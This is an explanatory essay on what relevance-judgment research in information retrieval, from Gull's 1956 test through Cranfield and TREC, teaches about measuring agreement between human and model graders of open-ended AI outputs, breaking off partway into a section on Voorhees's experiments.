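# What relevance-judgment research teaches about grading open-ended AI outputs

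## How search results and AI answers are graded

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that builds and tests search engines. To find out how well a search system works, researchers ask people to read documents and decide which ones meet a searcher's need. Each decision is a relevance judgment, and the person who makes it is an assessor. People who test AI models now do something similar when they have a person or a second AI model grade open-ended outputs such as essays, medical advice or refusals. Both kinds of test depend on these judgments, but two people often judge the same item differently. Search researchers learned this early, when disagreement ended their first large experiment.

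### The test that stopped

That experiment, which C. D. Gull reported in 1956, was meant to settle which of two ways of indexing technical reports worked better. The Armed Services Technical Information Agency (ASTIA), a US military body, used conventional subject headings. Documentation Inc., the librarian Mortimer Taube's company, used "uniterms", single words that users combine when they search. Each group indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for the same 98 requests, and judged its own results.

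Borlund (2013) reports in *Interactive Information Retrieval* that ASTIA's staff found 2,220 documents they considered relevant and Taube's staff found 1,560, but only 580 appeared on both lists. A common measure of agreement is overlap, the number of items both judges marked relevant divided by the number that at least one did. Here it is 580 out of 3,200, or 18%. That figure probably understates how much the judges agreed, since a group could not approve a document that its own searches had not found.

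So the groups looked at each other's finds and tried to reconcile. Each accepted some more documents. Even then, according to Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, they agreed on only 30.9%, and the test did not continue. (Borlund's final tally is 1,390 documents agreed and 1,577 in dispute, which would make 47%, so the two accounts must be counting different things. On either count the groups had no shared answer key.)

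Sanderson (2010) reports in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* that part of the trouble was that the two groups read the requests differently, and one took a more liberal view of relevance than the other. Cleverdon (1991) recalled in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* that at the end of the second day of meetings the groups were still arguing about what the first question meant. Neither side was neutral, since ASTIA had its own headings to defend and Documentation Inc. was in effect grading its own product. They also had no agreed procedure for settling disputes.

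### Fixed documents, fixed topics, one assessor

Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, England, designed his own tests with this failure in mind. The first, Cranfield 1, compared four indexing systems on 18,000 aeronautics papers and 1,200 questions. Each question came from one paper in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that paper, so the test needed no relevance judgments. All four systems succeeded 74 to 82% of the time.

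*On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) lists critics' complaints about this method: the questions were arguably unrealistic, finding one known paper is a poor test of a search, and the method didn't account for the useless papers returned with the right one.

Cranfield 2 brought judgments back, with one person in charge of each question. Cleverdon's team asked about 200 researchers who had recently published papers to state, as a question, the problem that their paper addressed. The researchers also rated the papers they had cited, on a scale of 1 to 5, for relevance to that question. Those cited papers became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months screening the documents against 279 questions. They sent each question's author any documents that looked relevant, and the author made the final decision. Robertson notes that the team made no attempt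 to get agreement between judges. The test no longer recorded disagreement, so disagreement could no longer stop it. Saracevic sums up the lesson that the field drew from Gull's experience as "Never, ever use more than a single judge".

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) took this design to a much larger scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run it every year since 1992, and 73 groups from 23 countries took part in 2025 (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*). In the classic form, NIST gives every group the same documents and topics. Each topic describes what a searcher wants. Each group uses its own system to produce a ranked list of documents for each topic. Assessors judge the relevance of a pool of documents, usually the top results from the participating systems, and NIST scores every list against the same judgments. The documents,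 topics and judgments together form a test collection, which other researchers can use for years.

A topic contains much more detail than a search query. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) includes several topics from a TREC exercise on COVID-19 research, which produced 69,318 judgments on 50 topics. One topic has the query "coronavirus quarantine", followed by a full question about best practices for maintaining quarantine in hospitals and at home. A narrative then explains that the searcher wants information on activities and on how long quarantine should last, for people exposed to the virus or infected with it. The narrative guides an assessor in roughly the way a grading rubric guides an examiner.

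Most of NIST's own assessors are retired intelligence analysts. Usually one assessor judges all the documents for a topic, and where possible it is the person who wrote the topic. This holds every system to the same interpretation of the topic, but it also makes one person's view the definition of a right answer. TREC sometimes departs from this practice. Its 2025 multilingual news track needed three assessors per topic, one for each language of the documents, and Soboroff and Awad accept that this adds noise because the assessors cannot think exactly alike.

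### From judgments to scores

Precision and recall are calculated from the relevance judgments. Suppose a collection holds eight documents relevant to a topic, and a system returns five documents, four of them relevant. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, here 4/5 or 0.8. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the system returned, here 4/8 or 0.5. Returning more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision. Recall is harder to establish because someone must also find the relevant documents that the system didn't return.

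Neither measure, in this simple form, distinguishes a superb document from a barely useful one, or rewards a system for putting the superb one at the top. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does both. Assessors give each document a grade, say 0, 1 or 2. The measure adds up the grades down the list, dividing each one by a number that grows with its rank:

$$DCG(n) = rel(1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{rel(i)}{\log_2 i}$$

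Here $rel(i)$ is the grade of the document at rank $i$. The total is then divided by the total for the best possible ordering, so that a perfect list scores 1. Sanderson works through two lists of five documents:

| Rank | Divisor | List 1: grade (credit) | List 2: grade (credit) | Best order: grade (credit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 (2.00) | 1 (1.00) | 2 (2.00) |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1 (1.00) | 0 (0.00) | 2 (2.00) |
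| 3 | 1.58 | 2 (1.26) | 2 (1.26) | 1 (0.63) |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0 (0.00) | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.50) |
| 5 | 2.32 | 1 (0.43) | 2 (0.86) | 0 (0.00) |
| Total | | 4.69 | 3.62 | 5.13 |

List 1 scores 4.69/5.13, or 0.91 (Sanderson has 0.92, from rounded totals), and List 2 scores 0.71. Both lists contain the same grades, so the whole difference comes from the order. Because nDCG divides by the best possible total, a system can score a perfect 1 on a topic with only three relevant documents, all of them mediocre, if it ranks those three first, as Sanderson also points out. A high nDCG therefore means that the system did well with the documents in the collection, but the searcher may still find little useful information.

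To see whether a change of assessor matters, researchers rank the same systems under each set of judgments and compare the rankings. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of systems and asks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Suppose one assessor's judgments rank four systems A, B, C, D and another's rank them A, C, B, D. Four systems make six pairs. Five keep their order, and one, B and C, is a swap. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of pairs:

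$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give -1. When there are no ties, the share of swapped pairs is $(1 - \tau)/2$, which here gives one pair in six, about 17%, as expected. This conversion is worth doing routinely because tau values are hard to interpret on their own. A tau of 0.9 means that one pair in twenty is swapped, or about 61 of the 1,225 pairs among 50 systems. Tau also counts a swap between the two best systems the same as a swap between the two worst, though only the swap between the best two changes which system comes first.

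### The parts of an AI grading

Most of this has a counterpart in tests of open-ended AI outputs. The evaluator starts with a set of prompts, which correspond to topics. The AI model under test writes an output for each one. A grader, who may be a person or another AI model, receives the output, normally with the prompt and some instructions, which may be a single sentence or a detailed rubric. The evaluator then combines the grades into a score and, if there are several models, a leaderboard.

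*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a model grader as a function that takes two inputs, the outputs to evaluate and a context that can include instructions, criteria and worked examples. (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI system that writes text.) Naming the model therefore doesn't fully identify the grader, because the same model with a different rubric is a different function and may return different grades.

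The form of the grading depends first on how many outputs the grader sees at once. A grader who sees one output scores or labels it on its own. TREC now does this in some tasks that ask systems to write an answer from the documents they find. In the 2025 round, assessors listed "nuggets", facts that a good answer should contain, and checked which of them each answer covered. Precision and recall then apply to nuggets much as they do to documents.

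In pairwise grading, the grader sees two outputs and says which is better. The public leaderboard long known as Chatbot Arena collects these preferences from visitors, who type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote. Visitors judge answers to their own questions, which makes this closer to Cranfield 2 than most AI grading is. Pairwise graders don't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means, but when the grader is a model, the order of the two outputs can influence its verdict. Al Masoud and colleagues call this position bias.

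Safety tests often use a pass/fail label. In HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests, a classifier model labels each output according to whether it carries out the harmful behaviour. The result is the percentage of attempts that got the model to do so.

TREC now also tests model graders. According to NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026), a new track called AutoJudge collects relevance labels from competing AI judges before the official human assessments are available, then ranks the judges by how well they correlate with those assessments.

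### New outputs and true rates

A search engine picks from existing documents, each with a fixed identifier. Once an assessor has judged a document relevant to a topic, any later system that returns it for that topic gets credit without anyone reading it again. An AI model writes a new output each time, and a small change of wording can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Soboroff and Awad regard this as a barrier to research. Grading generated answers takes a lot of labour, and the judgments are not reusable because nobody can match a new answer to one already judged.

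Model graders are appealing in large part because they can grade new outputs at any time. Because the outputs are new, the grader has to run every time someone runs the test, whereas a search collection from the 1990s still includes the judgments its assessors made then. Two AI scores taken a year apart may come from different versions of a grader, which may account for some of the difference between them.

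Recall also changes meaning for AI answers. Cranfield 2 could aim to find every relevant document because its collection had only 1,400 documents, but there is no list of all the good answers a model might have written. Recall can be calculated for AI answers only if someone decides beforehand what a good answer must contain, as TREC's assessors do with nuggets.

The purpose of a test matters as much as its material. *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2002) describes how researchers use Cranfield-style collections to compare the relative effectiveness of retrieval approaches. *TREC Lingo*, NIST's guide for newcomers, likewise describes ranking submissions by relative effectiveness. A safety team often needs an absolute claim, such as "Model A fails on 2% of these prompts," rather than a comparative one, such as "Model A does better than model B," because a decision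 to release the model may depend on the failure rate.

A grader can be good enough to rank two models but useless for measuring how often each one fails. Suppose that model A fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and model B on 40, and that the grader catches half of all failures and raises no false alarms. It reports failure rates of 1% for A and 2% for B, which puts the models in the right order but is half the true rate for each. If the release rule allows a failure rate of no more than 1%, A passes when it should not. The order is right here because the grader missed the same share of failures in both models, and it could be wrong if those shares differed.

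In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of a search system holding about 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. As Saracevic recounts it, searchers kept going on each request until the lawyers said they had enough to defend the case on that point. Precision was 79%, so most of what the lawyers saw was useful, but estimated recall was 20%, meaning the searches found only about a fifth of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron could estimate recall only because they had sampled documents the searches had not retrieved and asked the lawyers to judge those too. Similarly, a safety team that wants a true failure rate needs people to read a sample of the outputs that the grader passed.

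## How much graders disagree

Two people who read such a sample will disagree about some of the outputs. The three common measures of disagreement can give very different numbers for the same judgments.

### Raw agreement, overlap and kappa

Suppose that two judges read the same 100 documents. Each marks 10 of them relevant, and they coincide on 5.

| | Second judge: relevant | Second judge: not relevant | Total |
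|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: relevant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First judge: not relevant | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of documents on which the judges reached the same verdict, here 5 + 85 = 90 out of 100, or 90%. Overlap ignores the 85 documents that neither judge wanted, which leaves 5 out of 15, or 33%. Kappa compares the raw agreement with what chance would produce. If each judge had picked 10 documents blindly, both would pick a given document with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would skip it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would agree 82% of the time without reading a word. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond that, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

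$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Most of the 90% agreement comes from documents that were easy to reject. A judge who marked nothing relevant would also agree with each of these two judges on 90 documents, but would have zero overlap and zero kappa with them. Raw agreement becomes more misleading as the thing graders are looking for gets rarer. If an AI model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of prompts, a grader that passes every answer agrees with a perfect grader 99% of the time.

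Real judgments can be just as lopsided. Saracevic describes a 2002 study in which nine master's students re-judged 5,271 documents from 38 TREC topics. Among the documents that TREC's assessors had called not relevant, the students accepted only 1%. Among those the assessors had called relevant, the students rejected 25% and found another 36% only marginally relevant. In a collection where most documents are irrelevant, an overall agreement figure would mostly reflect the high agreement on irrelevant documents.

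Overlap can also mislead. Suppose the two judges had each marked 50 of the 100 documents as relevant and agreed on 25 of them. Overlap is again 33% (25 out of 75), but two people who each picked 50 documents at random would also agree on about 25, so kappa is zero. An overlap of 33% is no better than chance here, though it would be respectable if only one document in ten were relevant. Readers of a published agreement figure therefore need to know how common each verdict was, and ideally all four counts.

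### What studies of relevance judges found

Saracevic's review lists ten studies of how consistently people judge relevance. The earliest, by Resnick and Savage in 1964, tested whether people agree with themselves. Forty-six technical professionals said which of 34 technical reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, and did it again a month later. One group read the full documents, and the others saw only an abstract, a title or a citation. Self-agreement was 54% for full documents, 61% for abstracts, 63% for titles and 70% for citations, so the people with the most to read were the least consistent. (With about a dozen people per group, the differences between formats may be luck. The general level is harder to explain away.)

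In 1967, Rees and Schultz asked 153 judges in seven groups how relevant 16 documents on diabetes were to each of three stages of a real research project. Agreement was 40% and 44% within the two groups of medical librarians, 50% among medical students, 51% among hospital residents, 55% among scientists, and 56% and 58% within the two groups of medical experts. Knowledge of the subject seems to help, though even the experts often disagreed. Another 1967 study, of 230 psychology students, found a much weaker pattern. Correlations between judges at four levels of experience, from lowest to highest, were 0.41, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.44.

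The lowest figure on Saracevic's list, 3.5%, measures how differently people search. Haynes and colleagues studied 47 attending physicians and 110 trainees who searched MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, for help with their own clinical problems. Thirteen physicians with search experience and three librarians then repeated 78 of the searches. Of 1,525 relevant articles, all three groups found only 53. A physician with expertise in the topic decided which articles were relevant, so the 3.5% is not evidence that clinicians disagree about an article they have all read.

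Saracevic draws some generalizations from the list and asks readers to treat them as hypotheses. Overlap between different kinds of judges tends to be around 30%, though experts working in laboratory conditions can reach 80% or more. Less expert judges accept more documents as relevant than experts do. Overlap drops with every judge added. This is partly arithmetic, since another judge can only shrink the set of documents that everyone accepted and enlarge the set that at least one judge accepted.

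Saracevic also warns that the results are "hardly comparable", because the studies used different criteria, measures and methods. Agreement between the two judges in the example above could be reported as 90%, 33% or 0.44. It could also be reported as 50%, the share of one judge's relevant documents that the other accepted, which is how Saracevic calculated the figure for one of the studies. Comparisons are safer when they use the same measure. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) cites overlaps of 0.42 to 0.49 among three TREC assessors, and 0.33 between TREC's judgments and those of university students, though the two comparisons used different topics.

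### Where the disagreement comes from

Near-duplicate documents help show how often a judge is inconsistent, because different verdicts on nearly identical texts can hardly both be right. TREC collections contain many such pairs, such as a news story and its re-release, and one assessor usually judged both copies. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (2011), Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson looked at pairs in which the assessor had judged at least one copy relevant. The assessor gave the two copies different verdicts in 15 to 24% of these pairs, depending on the collection and the grading scale. The researchers checked samples of the pairs by hand and found that only about 3% were not really duplicates, so bad matching explains little of the inconsistency.

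Sanderson and colleagues concluded in their 2010 paper that the assessors' idea of relevance drifted as they worked. A careless slip can happen at any moment, so if slips were the whole explanation, contradictory pairs should be no further apart in the judging order than consistent pairs. In one web collection, contradictory pairs were 455 documents apart on average and consistent pairs 207. The distances were 248 and 165 in a second web collection, and 89 and 63 in a news collection. The 2011 paper found significant differences for both web collections but not for this news collection.

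The drift was greatest around the middle grade, "partially relevant". In the first web collection, switches between "not relevant" and "highly relevant" were probably slips rather than drift, because the pairs with those switches averaged 221 documents apart, hardly more than the consistent pairs.

Forgetting probably plays a part as well. Assessors were more consistent when they had seen similar documents between the two copies, which may have reminded them of their earlier reasoning. They were also more likely to call a document relevant if they had just called the previous one relevant, even among duplicates, where the text gave them no reason to change their judgment. For an alternative set of judgments on one year's topics, assessors ran their own searches and judged the ranked results, so similar documents tended to appear close together. They contradicted themselves on 8% of duplicate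 pairs, compared with 16% under TREC's usual procedure. Scholer and colleagues suggest planting duplicates among the documents to catch inconsistent judging, and an evaluator could do the same with AI answers.

Clearer instructions should help too, but there is little evidence for this. The first 100 TREC topics were about 60 words each, compared with 20 to 30 for later topics. Assessors contradicted themselves on 13% of duplicates for the long topics and on 16 to 19% in the later news collections. Scholer and colleagues thought this difference was too small to attribute to topic length.

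HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, has 5,000 scenarios and about 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. To check the grading, physicians decided whether answers met specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually graded each case, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

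Individual graders accounted for little of the disagreement. Which physician did the grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where it was clear and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. So an evaluator may be able to remove some disagreement by writing fuller scenarios, and need not assume that hard medical questions are the main cause. But these tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so nearly all of it has no known cause.

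Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because a physician's judgment varies from one occasion to the next. No physician graded the same case twice, so the size of this effect is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists reread biopsies showing atypical cells and agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time. Physicians agreed no better on cases in their own specialty, but this doesn't settle whether expertise matters, because each physician's specialty had to be inferred from the cases they had graded.

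Sometimes a judge changes a verdict for a good reason. Saracevic (2007) describes a study of 22 graduate students who worked on a report for a semester. Of the documents they considered relevant at the start, 82% were still relevant to them at the end. Their changed verdicts on the other 18% need not have been mistakes, because by then the students knew more and had a narrower idea of what they needed. Across several such studies, people kept roughly the same criteria but may have weighted them differently as the work went on. Classic search tests assume that relevance is stable, which keeps the tests manageable but doesn't match how people with a real task behave.

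### Mistakes and honest differences

In a classic TREC test, the person who wrote the topic can say what it means, so an assessor who reads it differently has departed from the intended meaning, even if their reading is sensible. No one has the same authority over what counts as safe, and two people can read the same chatbot conversation attentively, under the same instructions, and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

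Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recorded this disagreement instead of averaging it away. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for a balance of age and ethnic groups. Every rater answered 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 raters per conversation.

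A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label and the crowd's majority differed on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in only 4% the reverse. The experts appear to have applied a stricter standard. Carelessness doesn't explain the difference well, since the random mistakes of 104 people should mostly cancel out in a majority vote. Some raters may not have known a rule that they would have accepted if someone had explained it, while others may have understood the rule and still thought the conversation harmless. The votes don't distinguish between these two cases.

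Agreement varied somewhat with raters' backgrounds, but which ethnic group agreed most depended on the measure. It was Latine raters by one reliability statistic, but White raters when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ raters scored toxicity differently from people who belonged to neither group. A consistent difference between groups is some evidence that their outlooks differ, because random mistakes shouldn't follow group lines. But the difference could also arise because one group had less time or found the questions less clear. Aroyo and colleagues write that more work is needed to separate sincere belief from rater error and poor task design. A reasonable first step would be to show the same people the same conversations again, with the rule spelled out for some of them.

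The answer form itself can produce disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider raters who think that two answers are both reasonable but have to choose one. Suppose 20% of people find a comment plainly toxic, 30% find it plainly not toxic, and 50% think either label is defensible. If the undecided half choose "toxic" one time in five, the form records 20 + 10 = 30% for "toxic". If they choose it four times in five, it records 60%. Nobody's opinion has changed, but the majority label has flipped. For each item, Guerdan and colleagues write this as

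$$O = F(E\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the share of people who hold each view, $E$ describes lapses of attention, $F$ describes how people choose when they have to, and $O$ is what the evaluator sees.

This affects the choice of a model grader. Evaluators usually prefer the model that best matches people's single answers, but a model may find the same answers reasonable as people do and still pick a different one. When Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate toxicity, the usual procedure selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. They recommend asking raters to tick every answer they find reasonable. On a yes/no question, a "maybe" option can serve the same purpose. The method assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate, which is a problem for DICES-style data because a group that was merely less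 attentive would look like a group with different views.

### Agreement on professional and medical answers

People who grade professional work agree moderately to almost perfectly, depending on what the evaluator asks them. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built on real work tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. *MKA* (2026) also tests professional tasks, but its graders check one narrow pass/fail criterion at a time. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders gave partial credit for answers to business questions. All four papers also tried a model grader.

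| Test | Grader's task | People with people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Say which piece of work is better | 71% agree | 66% agree |
| *MKA* | Pass or fail one criterion | 99.8% agree | 96.2% agree |
| HealthBench | Decide if an answer meets a criterion | 55–75% agree | 55–75% agree |
| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Score a conversation | Kappa 0.45–0.64 | Similar |
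| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Give partial credit | 46.7% of scores within ten points | 40% of scores within ten points |

(The HealthBench range looks odd beside physicians who split on only 22.5% of cases. It probably comes from a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, although physicians chose "met" 77% of the time.)

Much of the variation in agreement seems to come from the kind of question graders are asked. *MKA* breaks the work into criteria specific enough that three raters were unanimous on 99.7% of them. *GDPval* has experts judge the work as a whole, and one may care about the analysis while another cares about the presentation. Specific criteria give cleaner data, but people who agree on every criterion could still disagree about which report they would rather hand to a client. Training doesn't always eliminate disagreement either. The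 experts who scored conversation skills still had moderate kappas after several rounds of calibration.

Developers often say that a model grader comes close to human agreement, and on these figures it often does, but the size of the remaining gap depends on how one states it. *MKA*'s grader reaches 96.4% of the human level of agreement, yet it disagreed with people 3.8% of the time, 19 times as often as people disagreed with each other (0.2%). *GDPval*'s five-point gap also grows after a correction for chance. If ties are rare and each side wins about half the time, blind guessing gives 50% agreement, and the two figures become kappas of roughly 0.42 and 0.32. The same rough correction gives the HealthBench physicians a kappa of a little under 0.4, since two graders who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases.

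A model can also agree with people as often as they agree with each other, yet still tend to score higher or lower than they do. In the business test, the model's scores were 6.4 points more lenient on average. When two people differ by ten points, one high and one low, their errors tend to cancel in an average over many answers, but a lenient grader's errors raise every average score it produces. This matters most for claims about absolute scores.

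In the same test, graders rated 96% of the automated grading as acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet human and model scores were within ten points of each other in only 40% of cases. People will often accept a grade they would not have given, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model grades as people do should collect the people's grades before showing them the model's.

### Consistent graders can still be wrong

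Evaluators can easily ask a model grader the same question many times, so they can measure its self-agreement much more thoroughly than Resnick and Savage could with people. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task. The average flip rate, the share of verdicts on a task that went against that grader's own majority, was 13.6%. Both models gave the same verdict all 50 times on about a third of the tasks, but on 8 of the 29, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. Two single runs disagree more often than the flip rate, because either run can go against the majority. For a task with a flip rate of 14% and two possible verdicts, they disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%, of the time.

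These numbers are probably near the worst of the range. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate and used two small, older OpenAI models as graders (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini). The order of the two answers also varied between runs, which may have caused some of the flips. The two graders agreed with each other on 76% of tasks, a kappa of 0.51. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

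Repeating the grading and taking the majority verdict reduces noise. On average, the majority of 11 runs matched the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. But the majority converges on the verdict the grader gives most often, and if that verdict is wrong, more runs make the error more consistent.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) shows how stable graders can be without being correct. Its 21 graders, models from nine providers, made about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with expert preferences, they matched people on 79 to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, which can't be the full explanation. With three equally common verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie), 85% agreement would still give a kappa of nearly 0.8. The percentage also leaves out comparisons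 that people called ties, while kappa includes them. Those ties probably account for a good part of the gap, since a grader may name a winner where people saw none. Yagubyan's graders similarly kept picking winners between answers whose average scores differed by less than half a point out of ten.

The clearest case of a consistent but unreliable grader is Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. On repeated runs over MT-Bench, it had the highest self-agreement in the study, 0.992 where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest position bias. Norman and colleagues showed it every pair of answers in both orders, so a fair grader would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half. High self-agreement doesn't rule out this bias, because a grader that always chose the first answer without reading either one would agree with itself perfectly.

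Swapping the order exposes that fault, but to find others, an evaluator needs questions with known answers. JudgeBench provides 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. On these pairs, Qwen's self-agreement was 0.979, but it picked the correct answer 65% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly lower self-agreement, at 0.974, and picked the correct answer 96% of the time.

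## Why system rankings can survive disagreement

In most experiments that replaced the relevance assessors, the order of the systems barely changed, even when the old and new assessors agreed on only about a third of the documents they marked relevant. Search researchers have relied on this result since the late 1960s.

The argument that system rankings can survive disagreement has four premises: assessors disagree about individual documents, their disagreements do not favour particular systems, each system's score is an average over many topics, and the researcher wants only the order of the systems, not their true scores. If all four hold, an assessor's odd verdicts help each system about as often as they hurt it, and over enough topics the better system still ranks higher. The second premise is the most likely to fail, because good test design cannot make assessors impartial between systems,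 whereas a researcher can add topics or decide to care only about the order.

NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?*, a slide from a talk about TREC, gives another reason. Most topics have a core of relevant documents that assessors agree on, and search systems tend to rank this core above marginal ones. Overlap counts every document equally, but most measures of a ranked list give the top ranks more weight. If two assessors disagree about documents far down the list, their judgments can therefore have low overlap and still give each system nearly the same score.

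### Three kinds of judge error

Suppose an assessor's judgments give system A a score of $m_{A,t}$ on topic $t$. One can split that score into four parts:

$$m_{A,t} = q_{A,t} + c_t + b_A + e_{A,t}$$

Here $q_{A,t}$ is the score A would get from the judge whose opinion counts, such as the person who will use the system. The other three terms are errors. The shared error $c_t$ raises or lowers every system's score on the topic by the same amount, as a strict assessor would. The style error $b_A$ arises when the assessor over-rates or under-rates the kind of result that A tends to return. The random error $e_{A,t}$ covers slips, tiredness and doubtful documents that could have gone either way. Averaging over $n$ topics and subtracting the same expression for system B gives the measured gap between them:

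$$\bar m_A - \bar m_B = (\bar q_A - \bar q_B) + (b_A - b_B) + (\bar e_A - \bar e_B)$$

The shared error cancels because it is the same for both systems. The random error remains, but if it is independent from topic to topic, its typical size over $n$ topics is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation in the gap on a single topic. Quadrupling the number of topics therefore halves it. The style error stays the same size however many topics there are.

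Suppose system A's true average is 0.50 and system B's is 0.47. A strict assessor who takes 0.08 off every score reports 0.42 and 0.39, so the gap is still 0.03. Suppose random error also changes the gap on each topic, with a standard deviation of 0.15, five times the gap. The order is then wrong 42% of the time on a single topic, but only 2% of the time when scores are averaged over 100 topics.

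Finally, suppose that the assessor likes something about B's results (long documents, perhaps, or for an AI model a confident tone) and gives B an extra 0.04 on average. The expected gap is now -0.01, and more topics make the wrong answer more likely:

| Topics | Typical random error in the gap | Chance of wrong order, no style error | Chance of wrong order, with style error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 42% | 53% |
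| 25 | 0.030 | 16% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 2% | 75% |
| 400 | 0.0075 | under 0.01% | 91% |

The percentages assume that random errors follow a normal curve. Repeating the test on new topics would not expose the style error, because the same assessor would make it again. An assessor with different tastes might expose it, which is why researchers have judged whole collections twice.

In practice, a shared error may be proportional, like that of the earlier grader that missed half of every model's failures. This shrinks the measured gap between models, and random error can reverse a small gap more easily than a large one.

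Averaging also reduces random error only if the errors are independent from topic to topic. TREC divides its topics among several assessors, so one assessor's habits affect only some topics. A model grader usually grades every prompt in a test. If it tends to score long answers higher, that bias affects every prompt and cancels only if the models being tested write answers of similar length. Adding prompts to a test with one model grader therefore reduces error less than the square-root rule suggests.

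### Tests before TREC

Saracevic found only seven experiments in four decades of search testing that measured how disagreement between judges affects results. Lesk and Salton ran the earliest, published in 1968, on Salton's experimental search system SMART. Eight librarians or students wrote 48 queries and judged 1,268 library science abstracts against them. Each then judged the abstracts against six queries someone else had written. The query writers and the second judges agreed on 30% of relevant documents. Lesk and Salton scored three search techniques against four sets of judgments: the query writers', the second judges', the documents both accepted, and the documents either accepted. The techniques ranked in the same order with all four sets.

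That was encouraging but not a hard test. Three techniques can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six. The third and fourth judgment sets were also just combinations of the first two.

In 1970 Cleverdon tested a larger set of systems, 19 ways of indexing the Cranfield 2 collection. Three experts in aerodynamics separately re-judged the documents retrieved for 42 of the questions, and the rankings based on their judgments had rank correlations of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94 with the original. In 1979 Kazhdan compared one expert's judgments with those of a group of thirty, on 60 queries in electrical engineering. With one exception, seven ways of representing the documents ranked in the same order under both sets of judgments.

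Burgin's study of 1992 shows how much of the stability comes from averaging. It used 100 queries about cystic fibrosis and four judgment sets. One came from the researcher who wrote the queries, and the others from nine fellow researchers, four postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Overall agreement among them was 40%. Averaged over all the queries, the choice of judges made no noticeable difference to how six document representations performed. On individual queries it often did. So even in a collection where the overall ranking is safe, a researcher cannot safely say which system did better on query 17. (Wallis and Thom, who had only seven queries to average over, found that the order of two techniques did depend on the judges.)

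### Voorhees's experiments

By the 1990s, TREC was comparing dozens of systems on much larger collections, usually with one assessor per topic. The older studies were too small to show that relying on one assessor was safe at that scale. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reported two larger tests.

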